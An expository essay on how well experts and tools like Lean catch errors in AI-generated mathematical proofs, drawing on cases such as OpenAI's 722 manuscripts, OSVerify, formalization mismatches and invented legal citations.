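A simple way to find out how often AI-written proofs mislead experts is to choose problems the experts have already thought about. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five research problems in combinatorial optimization, the study of how to find the best choice among a huge number of combinations. They supplied one or two background papers for each problem and withheld their own conjecture about the answer.

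GPT-5's solutions to the three easier problems were nearly correct. On one of these, its answer differed from what Feldman and Karbasi expected, and when they checked, they found their own conjecture was wrong. GPT-5 failed on the fourth problem, which required combining results from two papers. On the fifth, it proposed the algorithm they had in mind but failed to prove that it works as well as claimed.

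The fifth answer is the most instructive for a checker because it used the right algorithm but analysed it wrongly. An expert who recognises the algorithm has some reason to trust the analysis that follows. Feldman and Karbasi found the error by going through the reasoning in detail. Five problems in one field can't establish how often such answers would fool a less patient reader, and GPT-5 is now an old model.

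In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues released *First Proof*, a set of ten questions from their own research. They had already answered all ten but kept the answers encrypted for about a week. Liu reports that experts judged about five of an internal OpenAI model's solutions correct, and that a majority of assessors accepted six by Google DeepMind's Aletheia. OpenAI at first believed that its solution to the second question was probably correct too, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

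That false proof passed the company's first review, but it was soon found to be false because people who already had a correct answer were ready to comment. The organizers didn't grade the first batch themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that they used that batch to design a second set of problems, which they tested and graded as a formal benchmark between March and June.

Knowing the problem also helped judges outside mathematics. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents investigate the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. These are only two cases, and reviewers of truly new research won't have already done the work themselves.

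### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 families of mathematical problems, out of about 4,000 problems attempted. The company withdrew three of them the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

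Accounts differ about who found the sign error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems. A wrong sign is as simple a mistake as a wrong sum, but it is much harder to notice in a long technical proof.

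*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tests OSVerify, an AI checker in which one agent proposes errors and another tries to confirm them. OSVerify checked 11 of the preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its area. It reported nontrivial mistakes in all 11, and human experts confirmed them. In a separate number theory paper, OSVerify caught a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of review by leading AI systems had missed.

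OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) within days, while OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 papers in a small sample. This doesn't mean that nearly all the results are false, because the sample wasn't random and a proof with a nontrivial mistake may be easy to repair. The developers also have an interest in making their tool look good, although it passed other solutions that experts then confirmed. Even so, the comparison shows that the number of early corrections is a poor measure of the number of errors.

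Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT quoted by Infobae, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. More than half of the results have no machine-checked version, and these are his main concern.

Some of the papers also depend on one another. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that a 62-page proof about which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new, unconfirmed results from the same release. An error in either could undermine the proof even if its own 62 pages are correct.

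Many of the manuscripts are very hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 of the 372 families for reusable ideas and corrected some statements, but did not certify the proofs.

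Even experts who want a result may be unable to follow its proof. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had removed technical difficulties from his work. But he didn't know whether anyone understood it, and 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) reported in late November that nobody had yet verified it. If the proof is wrong, work that relies on it will have to be redone.

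### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

With a proof assistant such as Lean, people don't need to follow every step of a proof, because a small trusted program checks a version written in a formal language. If the program accepts it, with no steps skipped and no extra assumptions added, the theorem as written follows from the definitions and the standard axioms. It doesn't matter how long the proof is, whether the author is trustworthy, or whether anyone understands it.

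Checking a proof by computer can save people a great deal of reading. Liu describes a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in November 2026 and released as Lean code, reportedly about 17 million lines long, with a short note. Nobody could read all that code, but people only have to read the theorem, the definitions it uses and any added assumptions, because Lean can check the rest. 72news.ru mentions a report that researchers verified the proof within days.

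Machine checking has also settled doubts about older proofs. Harald Helfgott claimed in 2013 to have proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. He had to fix problems in the first version, and the argument grew to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the proof passed formal verification in November 2026. The same article describes how the company Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof fills tens of thousands of pages. The company reported finding 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

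The guarantee covers only the theorem as someone wrote it in the formal language, which may not be the theorem they meant. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. Lean therefore accepts a proof that "3 − 5 = 4 − 7" for natural numbers, because both sides equal 0, although the statement is false in ordinary arithmetic. The proof is valid, but most readers would take the statement to mean something different from what was proved.

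Such mismatches are common in first drafts. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians translated theorems from 50 papers in a leading journal into Lean, reviewed the translations, and then had AI systems look for mistakes.

| What the AI audits revealed | Papers |
|---|---|
| No mathematically significant problem | 32 |
| A mistake in the Lean translation | 11 |
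| A missing assumption in the published paper that made its theorem false | 7 |

So 22% of the translations were wrong even after human review. The researchers fixed these before publishing the dataset, and nobody has found another error since. The assumptions missing from the papers were mostly trivial ones that specialists supply without thinking, but a formal translation has to include them. In a larger public collection of 3,604 formal statements, contributors had made 511 corrections to translations by October 2026.

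A formal statement is easiest to check when it is short and uses standard definitions. About 42% of OpenAI's October results came with Lean proofs, but Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. One of the most important results, which limits where the Riemann zeta function can equal zero, takes up 199 pages in ordinary language. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard Lean library's definition of the function, so there is little room for a mismatch. Other theorems depend on many new definitions, any of which could be wrong.

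A machine-checked proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave an AI system a false proof that rewrites the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked the system to translate the argument into Lean, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean therefore accepted the theorem while the written argument was still wrong.

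Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's September 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One lemma in the paper controls a function using four more derivatives than the function itself requires. The Lean version needs five, so it proves a weaker claim. At another step, the paper and the Lean code use substantively different arguments. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the written proof, not that the proof is wrong.

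According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. This matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who borrows a lemma from the paper may be using a claim that neither a person nor a machine has checked.

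The greatest limitation for oversight is that most claims can't easily be written as formal statements. A program can check that a piece of code always returns a sorted list once someone has defined "sorted", but nobody has a comparable definition of an honest AI system.

### Errors that passed because nobody looked

Some errors pass expert review even though they are easy to detect. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers suing an airline submitted a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and the judge fined the lawyers responsible $5,000. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a trial judge in Georgia signed an order that relied on two cases that didn't exist, and an appeals court threw it out.

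Peer reviewers miss invented sources too. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, contained at least two references that an AI system had probably made up.

An invented reference may look normal, and spot checks may miss it. But a reviewer who runs a quick search for every reference will almost certainly catch it, even if she knows nothing about the subject.

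Readers could have looked at every line of von Neumann's proof and still accepted it, because finding the flaw required asking why a rule about averages should apply to individual results. Requiring lawyers and authors to run an automatic check of their citations would prevent many embarrassing failures, but it wouldn't help anyone find an error like von Neumann's.

### Errors missing from the record

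Case histories include only errors that somebody has found, so recent work looks more reliable than it is. An error in one of last year's papers that takes 30 years to discover won't appear in the record until the 2050s. Errors in famous results are also overrepresented, because those results attract more readers and their errors make better stories. Case histories also leave out the many correct proofs that reviewers accepted.

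Even a complete list of known errors wouldn't show how often review fails. Suppose a field published 1,000 proofs ten years ago, and readers have since found errors in ten of them. If readers find 5% of the remaining errors each year, about 25 of the proofs were probably flawed, and about 15 of those are still undetected. If readers find only 1% a year, about 100 were probably flawed, and about 90 are still undetected.
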